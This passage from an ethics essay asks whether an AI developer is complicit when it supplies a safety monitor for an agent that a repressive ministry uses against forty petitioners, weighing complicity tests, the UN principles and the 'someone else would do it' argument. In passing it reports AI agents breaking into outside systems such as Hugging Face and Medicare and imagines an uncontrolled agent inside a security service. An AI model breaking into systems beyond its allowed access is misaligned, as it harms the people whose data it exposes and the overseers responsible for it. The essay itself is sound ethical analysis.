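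Finally, the monitor makes the arrangement look respectable. The ministry can announce that an independent system checks its AI for safety, and the developer can repeat this to its shareholders. Both statements would be true, but people who heard them might reasonably assume that the system would have detected the persecution of forty people.

### The case that it is not

A password check does not find, follow or arrest anyone, and the ministry would have its agent, databases and police without it. The gas supplier was condemned under a test that looks at the effect of the assistance in the actual case, and here that test favours the developer. A fire alarm helps a prison keep operating, but hardly anyone would call its manufacturer an accomplice to the beatings in the cells.

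The reliability argument may also be too broad, since it would make the electrician who repairs the ministry's wiring and the company that updates its virus scanner complicit. Most people would want to exclude contributions below some threshold, and the tribunals' requirement of a substantial effect provides one. Whether three extra nights a month would meet it depends on the case. They probably would not for an operation of forty files, because the agent could finish them in a single night.

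The monitor mostly protects people who aren't officials. An agent that breaks into a tax office puts every taxpayer's records at risk. Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare were also outsiders when OpenAI's agents broke into their systems. An uncontrolled agent inside a security service could do more harm, because it would start with access to police systems. It could harm the petitioners too, if it copied their tax returns to a computer that criminals could reach.

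Refusing to provide a monitor might not help the petitioners. If the developer withdraws, the ministry will probably compile the same files with an open model that no outsider checks, which would put everyone else at more risk. Under the UN principles, companies facing this kind of problem should consider the harm that might follow from ending a relationship.

The developer's best argument is that a competitor would have taken its place. It is also the easiest argument to abuse, because any supplier can make it, and sometimes it is false. If the Cisco plaintiffs are right that China could not build the Golden Shield itself, a refusal by the few companies that could have built it might have delayed the system for years. The argument is plausible for forty files on petitioners, but much less so for a project that only the best closed models can manage, such as breaking into the phones of exiles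 who use good security. A developer that relies on the argument should say which of its customer's projects an open model could carry out.

### Selling the model and monitoring one the ministry already has

Most of the disagreement comes from conflating two decisions, whether to give the ministry a capable agent and whether to monitor an agent it will have anyway. The arguments for complicity are strongest when applied to the first decision, while the arguments against it mostly concern the second.

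When a developer sells the agent and the monitor together, the agent contributes more to the repression than the monitor does, and the monitor does not reduce that contribution. The developer cannot defend the sale by saying that the ministry would otherwise have used the agent without a monitor, because the developer could have refused to sell the agent. If a hesitant board approves the sale because of the monitor, the monitor has increased the harm. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the wrong is serious, the contribution may be large, and the developer knows or should know about it. The only missing element is a shared purpose, and the promise of secrecy makes its absence less certain.

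If a developer's model runs under a sealed monitor with an expiring key, the developer is still supplying the model, because each new key lets the ministry go on using it. This is true even if the government was decent at the time of the sale and only later turned repressive, which might seem to put the developer in the second position. Once the developer learns about the petition, it is responsible for any decision to renew the key, and withholding the key is the leverage it should use under the UN principles.

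An open-weight model is different because the developer cannot take it back. The developer may bear some responsibility for having published the weights, depending on what it could have foreseen, but monitoring adds little to that, because it helps the ministry only by reducing faults and perhaps allowing a few more nights of work. The developer's responsibility also depends on the terms on which it provides the monitoring. It could publish the password check for anyone to use, as software companies publish security updates, and a ministry could install it without asking. The developer would then have promised the ministry nothing, received no money from it and adapted nothing to its needs, so it would be hard to call this complicity in any serious sense. If the same developer signed a contract to maintain the ministry's copy and keep its operations confidential, it would become one of the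 ministry's suppliers.

If the ministry stole the model, the developer is even less responsible for the ministry having it, provided the developer took reasonable care of the weights. But the developer may know the model's faults better than anyone, including faults that could harm people outside the ministry. The ministry is unlikely to admit the theft by asking for help, and a private offer of support would reward the theft. The developer can avoid both problems by publishing a warning, or a check that works with any copy of the model. It would receive no reports, so it would not learn whether the ministry had used the check. Publishing would also help the ministry somewhat, since a model with fewer faults is worth more.

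Someone other than the original developer could also monitor an open or stolen model. A nonprofit with no other business in the country would have less to gain from overlooking the petition. It could insist that its monitor seal a record or report grave abuse, and it would not lose a sale if the ministry refused. But the ministry could then install the free password check and get most of the benefit without accepting the condition.
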